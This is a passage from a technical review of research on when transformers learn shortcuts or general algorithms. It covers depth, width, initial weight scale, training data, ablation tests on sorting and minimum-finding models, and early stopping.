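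This result complicates the view that shortcuts come from too little capacity. With the scratchpad, an eight-layer model has far more depth than each step requires, but it still failed on long strings until the recency bias steered it towards the right tokens. The position coupling in Cho and colleagues' parity experiment may have guided their six-layer models in a similar way.

Even a step-by-step solution may work only up to a limited length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn to track states by writing out each step. It also proves that the models extend to much longer problems on tasks where attention concentrates on the relevant token, but only to a fixed multiple of the training length on tasks where similar-looking tokens take some of the attention.

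Later evidence shows more directly what a model does when a sequence is too long for it to track exactly. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to combine a series of operations whose order matters. Beyond the length at which the models tracked the result exactly, reordering the earlier operations hardly changed their predictions. The models had recovered only a coarse property of the result and spread their guesses almost evenly over the remaining possibilities. With random rearrangements of three cards, for example, a method that ignores order can tell only whether the total rearrangement is odd or even. That leaves three of the six possible arrangements, so its accuracy on long sequences approaches one in three. This is close to Ye and colleagues' account, in which a model uses an exact method up to a limit and a cruder one beyond it. According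 to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), however, it is still unknown when training favours a particular shortcut of this kind over the other methods a model could use.

### How varied data weaken a shortcut

A model can learn a shortcut even when it has enough capacity for the training data. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task that a single layer can solve either properly or by a shortcut, and found that the training data determined which solution the model learned.

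In this task, a special trigger token appears twice in a sequence of random tokens, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. The general solution is an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the next token. In every training sequence, however, the number of random tokens before the first trigger, *ℓ*, equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If *ℓ* is 3, the answer is always in position 5 and the second trigger in position 9. The model can therefore learn to copy from position 5 whenever it is in position 9, without finding the earlier trigger.

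Kawata and colleagues prove that a single large update to each of the model's two weight matrices strengthens both solutions. If all the training sequences have the same *ℓ*, they strengthen the same positional link. With varied lengths, each sequence strengthens a different link, but all of them strengthen the search for the trigger. If a length *ℓ* has probability *q* in the training data, its positional link has a strength of roughly *q*/*ℓ*. The induction head's strength is roughly the sum of *q*/*ℓ* over all the lengths, so the balance depends on the ratio

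*R* = (largest value of *q*/*ℓ*) / (sum of *q*/*ℓ* over all lengths).

With a single length, *R* is 1. If *ℓ* is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, *R* falls to about 0.27, and for lengths from 8 to 13 it is about 0.21. Longer sequences therefore help even when the range is no wider. Having several triggers makes the general solution harder to learn, because each sequence strengthens the search for only one of them. The model generalises if *R* is below a threshold that is inversely proportional to the number of triggers.

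Longer sequences also take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues calculate that bringing *R* down to one over the number of triggers takes the least compute when each sequence length's share of the data is proportional to that length. With four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data.

Their experiments support the theory. One-layer models did better on sequences with unequal gaps when trained on a wider range of lengths, and they needed a wider range when there were more triggers. The researchers also measured how often a model copied the token halfway along the sequence, where the answer would have been in training. Models did this most often after training on a narrow range of lengths. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy alone, because the hypothesis predicted this specific wrong answer. A three-layer transformer with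 ordinary training showed the same trend, although the change from one solution to the other was more gradual.

Kawata and colleagues improved generalisation by widening the range of training data, and Ye and colleagues by narrowing it. The two remedies are compatible if variety helps only when the model can solve the added examples by the general algorithm. Two studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, also found that easier data can help with hard problems. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), mixing simple examples into the training data raised accuracy on the most complex ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on level 4 mathematics problems after training on levels 1 to 3 than after training on levels 1 to 5. A control experiment indicated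 that the smaller training set was not the reason. But neither result shows that the harder examples had taught the model a shortcut.

Besides variety, imbalance in the training data can help a model escape a shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that 77% of runs with highly imbalanced data and the larger model (two layers and two heads) generalised. The paper's explanation is that the model learns the shortcut so quickly that the examples contradicting it soon dominate the training signal and dislodge the shortcut. In this case, extra capacity was associated with escaping the shortcut.

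### What each view predicts when depth increases

Too much capacity and too little can both lead to shortcuts, but in different models. A model with too few layers for its training data cannot fit all of it with the general algorithm, while one with too many may fit it in ways that fail on other inputs. Under the two views, adding layers while keeping the training data the same should have different effects.

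| | Shortage of capacity | Surplus capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding layers | Fewer shortcuts, until every training example is within reach | More shortcuts, once the model has more layers than it needs |
| Hardest training examples | The general algorithm cannot solve them | The general algorithm and the shortcut both solve them |
| Change to the data that should help | Remove examples that are out of reach | Add examples on which the shortcut fails |

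If both views are right, generalisation should be best at an intermediate depth. Li and colleagues found this pattern on brackets, and Murty and colleagues found it on language. Neither study tests the shortage view well, though, because a simpler rule, such as counting the brackets, fitted every training example. A shallow model could therefore fit all the training data by using that rule.

The evidence for a capacity shortage is strongest where Ye and colleagues changed the data and kept the model the same. The evidence on depth is weaker because their deeper models did not behave as predicted. A better test would vary both depth and the longest training distance. If too little capacity is the cause, then on graphs with at least 28 nodes, for example, two-layer models should do best when the longest training distance is 9, and three-layer models when it is 27.

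Too little capacity cannot explain why Cho and colleagues' six-layer models did worse than shallower ones at adding numbers with position coupling, because one layer is enough for that task. It might explain why their one-layer model did well only with both padding and reversal. If the harder formats require more than one layer, the one-layer model had to fit its training sums some other way, and an easier format would have helped by making the general algorithm simple enough for one layer.

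## What trained models do with a layer they do not need

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses its spare layers. A six-layer model that fails on long sums might use all six layers for a shortcut, or it might use one and leave the others idle. If surplus capacity is the problem, the models that use their extra layers should be the ones that fail. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by training two-layer transformers on tasks that one layer can solve, then removing part of the second layer to see whether the models needed it. Some models did, and they handled long inputs better than the others in one task and worse in another.

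### Removing the second attention step

In the main task, the model reads a list of different whole numbers and writes them out from smallest to largest. Given 40, 7, 23, it should write 7, 23, 40. At every step after the first, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The numbers are random and lie between 1 and *N*, the vocabulary size.

Each layer had one attention head, and the models used no positional encoding. They trained for 60,000 steps on lists of 16 numbers, with 4,096 new random lists in each step, so memorising lists could not help.

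The researchers then switched off the attention step of the second layer but kept its feed-forward network. Almost every model either went on sorting perfectly or got nearly every list wrong. They call a model single-stage if it can sort without the second attention step and two-stage if it cannot. Switching off the first attention step ruined every model's sorting. All the models saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights could have determined which type they became.

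Both types sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but only the two-stage models also sorted much longer lists almost without error. The single-stage solution is therefore a shortcut, even though it uses less of the model.

Removal tests can overstate or understate how much a model needs a component. Switching off a component usually means setting its output to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the model. The model might fail because it receives an unfamiliar input rather than because it has lost a computation it needs. Replacing the output with its average is a common alternative. Removal can also understate a component's role, because other components can seem to make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that this makes removal an unreliable measure of what a component does. Ahmad,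 Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, traced much of this apparent repair to components that oppose a signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, so the net effect looks small.

Neither error is likely to explain the split in the sorting models. In single-stage models, the second attention step almost never attends to the number the model writes next, and only one feed-forward network comes after it to compensate. In two-stage models, the researchers also left the second attention step in place and forced it to attend to a wrong number. The model then wrote that wrong number nearly every time, except at the smallest gaps between numbers.

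### Two ways to find the next number

Suppose the list contains 20, 34, 37, 41 and 90, and a single-stage model has just written 20. Its first attention step puts most of its weight on 34, but some on 37 and 41 as well. This produces a blend of the numbers, from which the rest of the network has to identify the next one. The model's answer can be right even when the largest weight is on the wrong number. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention. Gatmiry and colleagues call these numbers the candidate set, and suggest that the feed-forward networks and the output layer select among them.

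In two-stage models, each attention step had only about 1.5 candidates at the training length. Each step's role depended on the gap between the current number and the next one up. At a gap of 1, most two-stage models still found the right number without the second step. As the gap grew, the first step attended less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written. By a gap of 20, forcing the first step towards a wrong number hardly affected the answer unless the change also passed through the second step.

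At medium gaps, the first step also seems to help the second by setting an upper limit. If the first step attends to 37 in the example, the second has to search only between 20 and 37, where it finds 34. At average gaps, the second step attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. To test whether the first step sets a limit, the researchers fixed the current number at 250 and moved the first step's target upwards. The second step's target rose too and usually stayed below the first's, but levelled off at about 300. This is consistent with the second step following the limit only over a short range.

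### How longer lists crowd the numbers together

Longer lists draw on the same vocabulary, so their numbers are closer together. For a list of *K* numbers from a vocabulary of *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1), and the share of gaps that are exactly 1 is *K* / *N*. The table gives these figures for a vocabulary of 256, and the expected number of runs of six consecutive numbers, such as 50 to 55.

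| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 | Runs of six per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.000005 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.05 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 3.7 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 251 |

A model that failed on every run of six would get only about one list in 180,000 wrong at the training length, but nearly every list wrong at length 128. Its training loss could be close to zero, and an ordinary in-distribution test would probably not reveal the problem.

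Gatmiry and colleagues found this kind of weakness in single-stage models, which could not sort lists made up entirely of consecutive numbers, even short ones, whereas two-stage models could. Training on longer lists reduced the problem. After training on lists of 32, single-stage models got 89% of the steps right on fully consecutive lists of that length. If errors were independent, they would sort only about 3% of such lists without a mistake. Two-stage models made no errors, although a list like this would come up by chance only about once in 10^39 lists.

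After training on lists of 64, even the single-stage models made no errors on consecutive numbers. But long training lists contain few large gaps, and every model failed abruptly above some maximum gap. That maximum shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models, which use both attention steps, could usually handle larger gaps.

On lists eight times the training length, the first attention step had 8.7 candidates in a single-stage model and 3.1 in a two-stage one. The more numbers a single-stage model blends together, the harder it should be to pick out the right one.

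### Finding the smallest number and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained models to name the smallest number in a list. The training lists again had 16 numbers, this time between 1 and 4,096 and with repeats allowed. One layer can solve this task because repeats do not change the answer. The models again differed in whether they needed the second attention step, but unlike in sorting, the single-stage models did better on long lists.

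Two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the smallest. This is rare in short lists but common in long ones. On average, the second-smallest number exceeds the smallest by about 240 in a list of 16, but by only about 16 in a list of 256.

Single-stage models handled crowding better than two-stage models but handled repeated numbers worse. The researchers suggest this is because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. If the smallest number has score *a*₁ and each of *n* copies of a rival has score *a*₂, the smallest number gets more weight than all the copies together only if *a*₁ − *a*₂ > ln *n*. Ten copies require a margin of 2.3. Repeats become more common in longer lists, but many copies of the same rival stay rare. In a list of 256, each possible value appears only 1/16 times on average. Long lists therefore expose the weakness of the two-stage models much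 more than that of the single-stage models.

The third task was to make change by always subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 30 and an amount of 47, the model should write the remainders 17, 5 and 0. The researchers trained the models on sets of eight coins and tested them on larger sets. Many models depended on the second attention step to some degree, rather than falling into two clear groups as before. Those that depended on it more tended to generalise better, as in sorting, but the link was weaker. The researchers did not work out which sets of coins caused the failures.

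Removing a layer shows whether a model needs it, but this alone doesn't reveal whether the model has learned a shortcut. Needing the layer was associated with success in sorting but with failure in finding the smallest number. Anyone using the test on a new task would first have to find out which solution fails on long inputs.

The results on finding the smallest number are still good evidence that using surplus capacity can hurt generalisation. The models had the same size and training data, but those that used a layer they did not need did worse on longer inputs. The sorting results are equally good evidence that using surplus capacity does not always hurt generalisation.

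### What decides which solution a model learns

A model's weights start as small random numbers, whose standard deviation is called the initial scale. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers and a vocabulary of 128, 26 of 100 sorting models learned the two-stage solution, which generalises. When Gatmiry and colleagues raised the scale of the second layer to 0.013, all 100 learned it. When they instead raised the scale of the first layer to 0.012, none did. The number of parameters was the same throughout.

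The researchers think that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates and learns first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything, too little error remains to train the second. This would also explain why the second attention step of a single-stage model rarely attends to the right number.

*Get rich quick* (2024) proves for a simplified network that the layers' relative initial scales and learning rates affect how far training produces useful internal features. In nonlinear networks, faster learning in the early layers can speed up the development of these features, and it shortened the delay before generalisation on modular arithmetic. In sorting, however, giving the first layer a head start led to the solution that fails on long lists.

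Steering towards the second layer can also go too far. Some of the models with a second-layer scale of 0.013 generalised less well than ordinary two-stage models. The worst one seemed to rely too much on its second layer, so the first was no longer doing its share on small gaps. (The overall initial scale matters as well, though less predictably.)

Harder tasks also produced more two-stage models. Nearly all models were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64, but most were two-stage with a vocabulary of 512. With a larger vocabulary, the model must tell more numbers apart in vectors of the same width, which may be too much for one attention step.

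Increasing the width had the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256, every model of width 32 was two-stage and no model of width 80 was. At a width of about 61, a model was equally likely to be two-stage or not. Each figure comes from 70 models that had learned the task. The suggested explanation is that wider vectors leave more room to keep the numbers apart, so the first attention step can do the job with small weights, which training reaches easily when the initial weights are small.

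For sorting, extra depth and extra width have opposite effects on generalisation. The second layer gives the model a way to generalise, but extra width makes the model less likely to learn it. Going from a width of 32 to 80 multiplies the number of weights in the layers by about six. The wider model could still represent the two-stage solution, but a shortcut was easier to learn. In this way, surplus capacity could hurt generalisation even when the shortcut needs fewer layers than the general algorithm.

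Gatmiry and colleagues report the type of solution at each width, not the accuracy on long lists, so the harm from width is an inference from how the two types behaved elsewhere. Their widths also go no higher than 80. On the counting task of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, extra width lowered the success rate at first and then raised it again, and the same might happen with sorting in much wider models.

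### Four layers and several heads

A two-layer model has only one layer to spare, so Gatmiry and colleagues also trained 50 models with four layers. With equal initial scales, some needed two attention steps to sort, some three and some all four, but none could sort with only the first. By contrast, about three-quarters of the two-layer models with the same vocabulary and initial scale were single-stage. More depth seems to have made the shortcut rarer here, although the four-layer models also had a slightly lower learning rate and trained for a third as many steps.

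Halving the initial scale of the last three layers produced 14 models that needed only the first attention step. Those 14 failed on long lists, and all the others generalised. The researchers did not find the same clear division of work by gap in the deeper models, so the explanation for two-layer models may not extend to four-layer ones.

Extra heads changed the results more. One-layer models failed on long lists with one head but succeeded with two heads and the same number of parameters. Two-layer models with two heads per layer generalised at every width and initial scale tested, whether or not they used the second attention step. Extra width therefore seems to harm only models with one head per layer.

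Models also used spare heads differently from spare layers. In one test of 20 one-layer models with two heads each, removing one of the two heads ruined the performance of every model, even though either head was large enough to solve the task alone. Heads that a model could do without became more common only when there were four or eight per layer.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) offers a possible reason why a second head helps. The researchers trained one-layer models with two heads and no feed-forward network to sort lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50. The heads usually divided the range between them, each copying the numbers from its own stretches. The researchers argue that a head can separate neighbouring numbers more sharply when it covers shorter stretches. That could protect a model from crowding, but they did not test longer lists.

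They also found that the gaps in the training data determined how a model used its second head. When the average gap was 4.7, the heads divided the range. When it was 2.2, the second head weakly opposed the first, and removing it left accuracy unchanged. If the gaps were very uniform, training almost switched one head off. In these models, as in those of Gatmiry and colleagues, the training data influenced whether spare capacity went unused.

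The results on heads suggest that the second layer may not be surplus for sorting. In theory one layer is enough if it is wide enough, and in practice one layer with two heads was enough. But if a single head of width 64 cannot sort lists of every length, the general algorithm needs something from the second layer, and single-stage models fail because the part they use has too little capacity. Training on longer lists made these models better at handling small gaps but worse at handling large ones, which supports this reading. The second layer is more clearly surplus for finding the smallest number, because single-stage models did well on long lists in that task.

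### Layers that share out the same work

A model can leave a spare layer idle, use it for a different method, or use it to carry out the same computation in smaller steps. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages for which the best way to predict the next word takes seven steps. Models with more than seven layers spread the same sequence of internal changes across all their layers.

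Large language models may do something similar. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to predict the internal vectors of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. The paper also found no sign that models used more layers for questions with more reasoning steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested models on puzzles about family relationships. They found limited evidence that models do use more layers for harder problems, and clearer evidence after fine-tuning the models on the puzzles.

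Stretching complicates the removal test. If a one-layer computation is spread over six layers, removing any of them may break it, and the model will seem to need all six. Some of the four-layer sorting models may have spread their computation this way. The test is easiest to interpret when removing a layer does not hurt performance.

Extra depth can also make little difference. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained sorting models with 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers on lists of up to 20 numbers, most of which had five or fewer. Going from two layers to four improved accuracy on lists of 50, but adding more layers did not help further. Every model correctly sorted less than 1% of lists of 100.

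A two-layer model did far better with different training. Awasthi and Gupta also taught one to find the next larger number after a given number in a list, a search that sorting repeats. With more training data, some of it containing many repeated numbers, this model sorted 92.6% of lists of 100. Without the extra task, a two-layer model's accuracy stayed close to zero on the same kind of data. Two layers were therefore enough for much longer lists, so a lack of layers was not why the larger models had failed.

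### What the same test could show about addition

A two-layer sorting model of width 64 has about 98,000 weights in its layers, several hundred times fewer than the six-layer addition models of Cho and colleagues. The addition models also relied on positional encoding, which Gatmiry and colleagues left out of the sorting models, partly because early trials with it produced algorithms that were harder to interpret. Two heads were enough to prevent the failure in sorting, so we cannot safely assume that the addition models, which had eight heads per layer, failed in the same way.

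The crowding explanation does not carry over easily to addition either. In sorting, each search gets harder as the list grows because the numbers are closer together. When adding numbers with random digits, computing the digit in a given place is no harder in a long number than in a short one. Length does change the number of tokens that attention has to choose from and how often padding zeros replace real digits.

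A removal test on the six-layer models would still be informative if it included both runs that reached 200 digits and runs that failed. One would switch off attention steps, starting from the last layer, until accuracy on short sums fell, and then compare how many layers the successful and failed runs needed.

| Outcome | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Failed runs need more layers | Using the spare layers does harm, as in finding the smallest number |
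| Failed runs need fewer layers | The shortcut leaves layers unused, as in sorting |
| Both need the same number, fewer than six | The number of layers in use does not explain the failures |
| Both need all six | The work may be spread out, so the test does not settle the question |

Attention patterns could provide further evidence. The one-layer model that Cho and colleagues examined has one head for adding digits and another for detecting carries. If a failed six-layer run shows the same patterns on short sums, researchers could force its attention onto exactly the corresponding tokens in a 200-digit sum. If this corrected the answers, the model would have learned the right method but attended imprecisely; otherwise, a shortcut would be more likely.

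Another possibility is to turn the trained model into a readable program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers in a language similar to RASP-L, then removed every part that hardly affected the output. They counted a program as faithful if it matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. They often found short, readable programs for models that generalised to longer inputs, but the method failed for models that did not generalise, which suggests that those models used a more tangled computation.

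If the method worked on the successful six-layer addition runs but not on the failed ones, the failed runs would probably have learned something other than the general algorithm. That result would not show what they had learned instead. The method may also be hard to apply to six-layer models, because the program it starts from grows exponentially with model size. Huang and colleagues had to unfold and prune this program in stages even for small transformers.

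## Whether the harm comes from size or from training

Gatmiry and colleagues changed which solution their sorting models learned by altering the starting weights, without changing the number of parameters. Training settings could also explain the drop that Cho and colleagues saw at six layers. They used the same learning rate and number of training steps at every depth, and settings that suit a one-layer model may not suit a six-layer one. To find out whether surplus capacity itself does harm, researchers would have to give each size a suitable training length, initial scale and amount of regularisation. No experiment has yet done all of this, but several have varied one or two of these settings, and the apparent effect of size often changed.

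### Larger models that trained for too long

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, trained language models on knowledge graphs, which store facts in three parts, such as (DC, is the capital of, USA). Some facts follow from others by a rule. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers held back some facts, trained the models on the rest and tested whether they could complete the missing ones. Each question gave one entity and a relation, and the model had to pick the other entity from ten options. The researchers replaced all the names with random codes so the models could not use what the names mean.

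The researchers began with a real graph of 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. They then generated artificial graphs from known rules that each chained two to four facts together. Their models ranged from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On the real graph, larger models fitted the training facts better, but test loss first fell and then rose as model size increased.

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, concluded that "overparameterization can impair reasoning performance due to excessive memorization". One of its results also suggested that training length mattered. On an artificial graph, the model size with the lowest test loss shrank as training went on and settled only after about 4,000 steps. Most of the experiments ran for 10,000 steps, by which point a model had been trained on each fact in a 100,000-fact graph about a hundred times.

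The revised version, for the 2026 ICML conference, makes the weaker claim that extra parameters hurt only in combination with too much training. The U-shape now appears only after prolonged training, and larger models can match the best loss if training stops in time. The paper scores each model by the lowest test loss that model has reached so far. It defines the optimal size as the smallest one that comes within a small margin of the best loss, so a larger model that matches this loss is bigger than necessary but no worse.

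Even the weaker claim depends on the training settings. All the models had the same learning rate and no weight decay, though weight decay might have limited memorisation in the larger ones. The researchers also used the test loss to pick the best point in each model's training. Anyone applying the method would need a separate set of held-out facts to decide when to stop.

Part of the U-shape in the loss could also come from larger models being more confident in their mistakes. Accuracy on the real graph dropped only slightly in these models, but loss also depends on confidence and can rise a lot while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 on those and 0.1 on the others. Its average loss is 0.76. If more training moves these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.001, the loss rises to 2.08, although the model still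 gets 70% right.

### An optimal size that depends on what there is to store

Wang and colleagues found that the optimal size grew roughly in proportion to a measure of the graph's complexity, which they call graph search entropy. It describes how unpredictable a random walk along the graph's facts can be:

*H* = *N* × (log *λ* + *H*ʳ).

Here *N* is the number of entities, log *λ* is the largest possible uncertainty per step about which entity comes next, and *H*ʳ is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities link to which. If every entity has eight outgoing links, each with a different relation, log *λ* and *H*ʳ are both 3 bits, and a graph of 10,000 such entities has an entropy of 60,000 bits.

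Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model had about 124 more parameters for each extra bit of information in the graph, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. Doubling the graph in the example would therefore require about 7.4 million more parameters. A linear fit explained 85% of the variation in optimal size and closely predicted the optimal size for the real graph. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times as much, but they measured information differently.

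The revised paper also derives the proportionality from some assumptions. Because the names are random, a model must store separate information about each entity, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount. The number of parameters must therefore grow at least in proportion to the information. The paper also constructs a one-layer transformer to show that a number of that order is enough. The proof is about the smallest model that can do the task, so it gives no reason why a larger one would do worse.

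The task is only partly algorithmic. As in addition, the answer follows from applying rules in several steps. But an addition problem contains all the information needed to solve it, while here the model must have memorised the facts that the rules connect. The test also does not measure length generalisation, because its questions are no longer than the training examples.

The experiments on artificial graphs suggest that the optimal model size depends mainly on how much the model has to store. The optimal size grew with the number of facts, entities and relations, but raising the number of rules from 5 to 50 had no significant effect. Addition has few rules and no facts of this kind, so we cannot use the figure of 0.008 bits per parameter to estimate how large an addition model should be. Wang and colleagues also warn that their results do not apply directly to language models trained on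 large collections of text.

### Why stopping early can help or hurt

Stopping training early hurt generalisation in the 2023 study of question formation by Murty and colleagues, in which models of intermediate depth generalised most often. Earlier researchers had stopped training when in-distribution accuracy stopped improving, and had reported accuracies below 20% on the test sentences. At that point, Murty and colleagues' own models averaged below 40% on questions and below 50% on verb forms. With longer training, the average across seeds reached 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect.

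The two studies differ in when the general solution appears. On the knowledge graphs, larger models reached their lowest test loss fairly early, and further training raised it. On the language tasks, models fitted the training data first and learned the grammatical rule much later.

The researchers also chose the stopping point differently. Wang and colleagues used the test loss, the quantity they wanted to minimise. Choosing the saved version with the lowest test loss can't make the score worse, because the final version is one of the options. The earlier language studies used in-distribution accuracy, which could not distinguish the grammatical rule from the simpler one. Accuracy on the test sentences would have given the researchers a reason to continue training.

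In-distribution accuracy is an equally poor guide for addition. Cho and colleagues may have chosen the checkpoints in their depth comparison by loss on 200-digit sums, as they did in another experiment. If so, training for too long cannot explain why the six-layer models did worse, but those models could still have trained too briefly or with an unsuitable learning rate.

For the language tasks, the learning rate is a less likely explanation. Murty and colleagues tried three learning rates, and 0.0001 worked best in all their experiments. They also looked inside the models for an explanation of the effect of depth. The weights grew during training at every depth, and their size did not distinguish the successful depths from the others. The successful models' computation came closest to a tree, in which the model combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences.

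Later work on the same tasks has concentrated on the data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 seeds per setting, but always with six layers for questions and four for verb forms. Their results therefore do not test the finding that intermediate depths do best, but they show how much the data matter at a fixed size. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy some ordinary statements. All 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", whereas most seeds favoured the rule when all of the copied statements had one.

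Qin and colleagues also found that accuracy on the test sentences swung during some runs while in-distribution accuracy stayed stable. In their experiments on question formation with mixed data, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. As with reversed addition, a comparison between models could therefore depend on when training stops.

Li and colleagues' bracket experiment is the closest later support for the idea that extra depth causes harm. Adding a third layer made the simpler rule more common, but this effect depended on weight decay, so it too may not hold with other training settings.

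### Over-memorisation during fine-tuning

Training for too long can also cause damage that accuracy on familiar problems does not reveal. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on examples of a particular task. They call a model over-memorised if it has high perplexity on test problems but still answers them accurately. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is high when the model gives the reference solution a low probability, even if it finds the right answer another way.

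The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared its accuracy after three and ten passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "other tests" are six collections of problems from outside the training distribution.

| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| The same, with a neutral sentence added | 74.1 | 72.4 |
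| Average of six other tests | 60.2 | 58.1 |

After ten passes, perplexity on the school problems was several times higher, yet accuracy on them had risen slightly. Accuracy fell when the prompt began with an added harmless sentence or when the problems came from other collections. These losses were small, and the over-memorised model did better on one of the six tests. Size cannot be the cause, because both sets of results come from the same model. Lowering the learning rate delayed over-memorisation but did not prevent it.

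Perplexity did rise with the number of trained parameters. Some of the models used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With the same settings, perplexity was higher when the researchers also trained some of the original weights, and higher still when they trained the whole model. This fits the idea that more trainable parameters make memorisation easier. But a learning rate that suits one method can be too high for another, so the training settings may explain part of the difference.

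The knowledge-graph and fine-tuning studies show why a comparison of sizes needs both accuracy and loss. An overconfident model can seem to have lost an ability it still has if it is judged only by its loss, and accuracy on familiar problems can miss a decline that appears only when the problems change.

### Small and large starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues mostly varied the initial scale of one layer relative to another. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the overall initial scale can also determine whether a model learns a general rule. In their simple arithmetic task, four symbols stand for operations on a number: *a* adds 5, *b* adds 1, *c* subtracts 2 and *d* subtracts 8. Given "23 *a* *b*", for example, the model should answer 29.

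The researchers trained the model on 15 of the 16 possible pairs of operations and deliberately gave one pair the wrong answer. They taught the model that *c* followed by *d* subtracts 6, although the two operations together subtract 10. They then tested it on the unseen pair, *d* followed by *c*. A model that applies the operations one at a time should subtract 10, whereas a model that has learned each pair as a unit and ignores the order should subtract 6.

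The standard deviation of the starting weights was *d*^(−*γ*), where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer and *γ* is called the initialisation rate. A higher rate means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, a rate of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a rate of 0.8 gives about 0.008. Models with two to six layers tended to subtract 10 when their starting weights were small and 6 when they were larger. With even larger starting weights, the deeper models did badly on new examples of the pairs they had trained on.

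Extra depth therefore did the most harm when the starting weights were too large. This comparison is fairer than most because the researchers tried nine learning rates for every combination of depth and initial scale. However, they chose the best of the nine by accuracy on the unseen pair, separately for each of the two possible answers. The results therefore show what a model of each depth can learn with a good learning rate, but not how often it does.

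Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with small starting weights begins with a very simple function and becomes more complex only as far as the data require. This would make four operations easier to learn than ten separate rules, one for each unordered pair of operations. The trained weights support this explanation. In models that started with small weights, many units had weights pointing in the same few directions, so a wide layer worked much like a narrower one. A model can therefore have many surplus parameters without learning a more complex function. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay had a similar effect in a three-layer model.

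In a follow-up paper, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) held back both orders of *c* and *d*. At a rate of 0.2, the models handled neither new examples of familiar pairs nor the unseen pairs. At 0.5 they handled only the familiar pairs, and at 0.8 they handled both.

The follow-up also tested addition, training models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 except those in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. This removed about 4% of the million possible sums in one block, so that a model could not answer them by imitating very similar training examples. Small starting weights or strong weight decay generally led to good results on the missing sums, while large starting weights or weak weight decay did not. This was true of both a two-layer model with one head and the larger GPT-2 architecture,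 so the larger model was not bound to learn a shortcut. The numbers in the missing sums were no longer than those in training, so the experiment did not test length generalisation.

### When the best settings change with size

Larger models may also need a different initial scale. A common default for language models sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to 0.02 at every width, while another common rule sets it to one divided by the square root of the width (a rate of 0.5). The two agree at a width of 2,500. The default's weights are half as large as the rule's at a width of 625 and twice as large at 10,000. A researcher who widens a model but keeps the default therefore also changes its initial scale relative to its width.

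*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules in language models with 50 million to 800 million parameters, using the same weight decay. The fixed default gave a lower test loss in the smaller models, but this advantage disappeared as the models grew, because its loss levelled off while the loss with the width-dependent rule kept falling. Testing only the default would have suggested that extra size had stopped helping.

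They also trained two larger sizes, combining smaller starting weights with stronger weight decay. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.8% to 40.2% at 0.9 billion parameters and from 52.8% to 63.8% at 2.4 billion. Since both settings changed, these results do not show how much each contributed. They used an initialisation rate of 1 for the smaller model but 0.58 for the larger one, because training tends to become unstable when a large model starts with very small weights.

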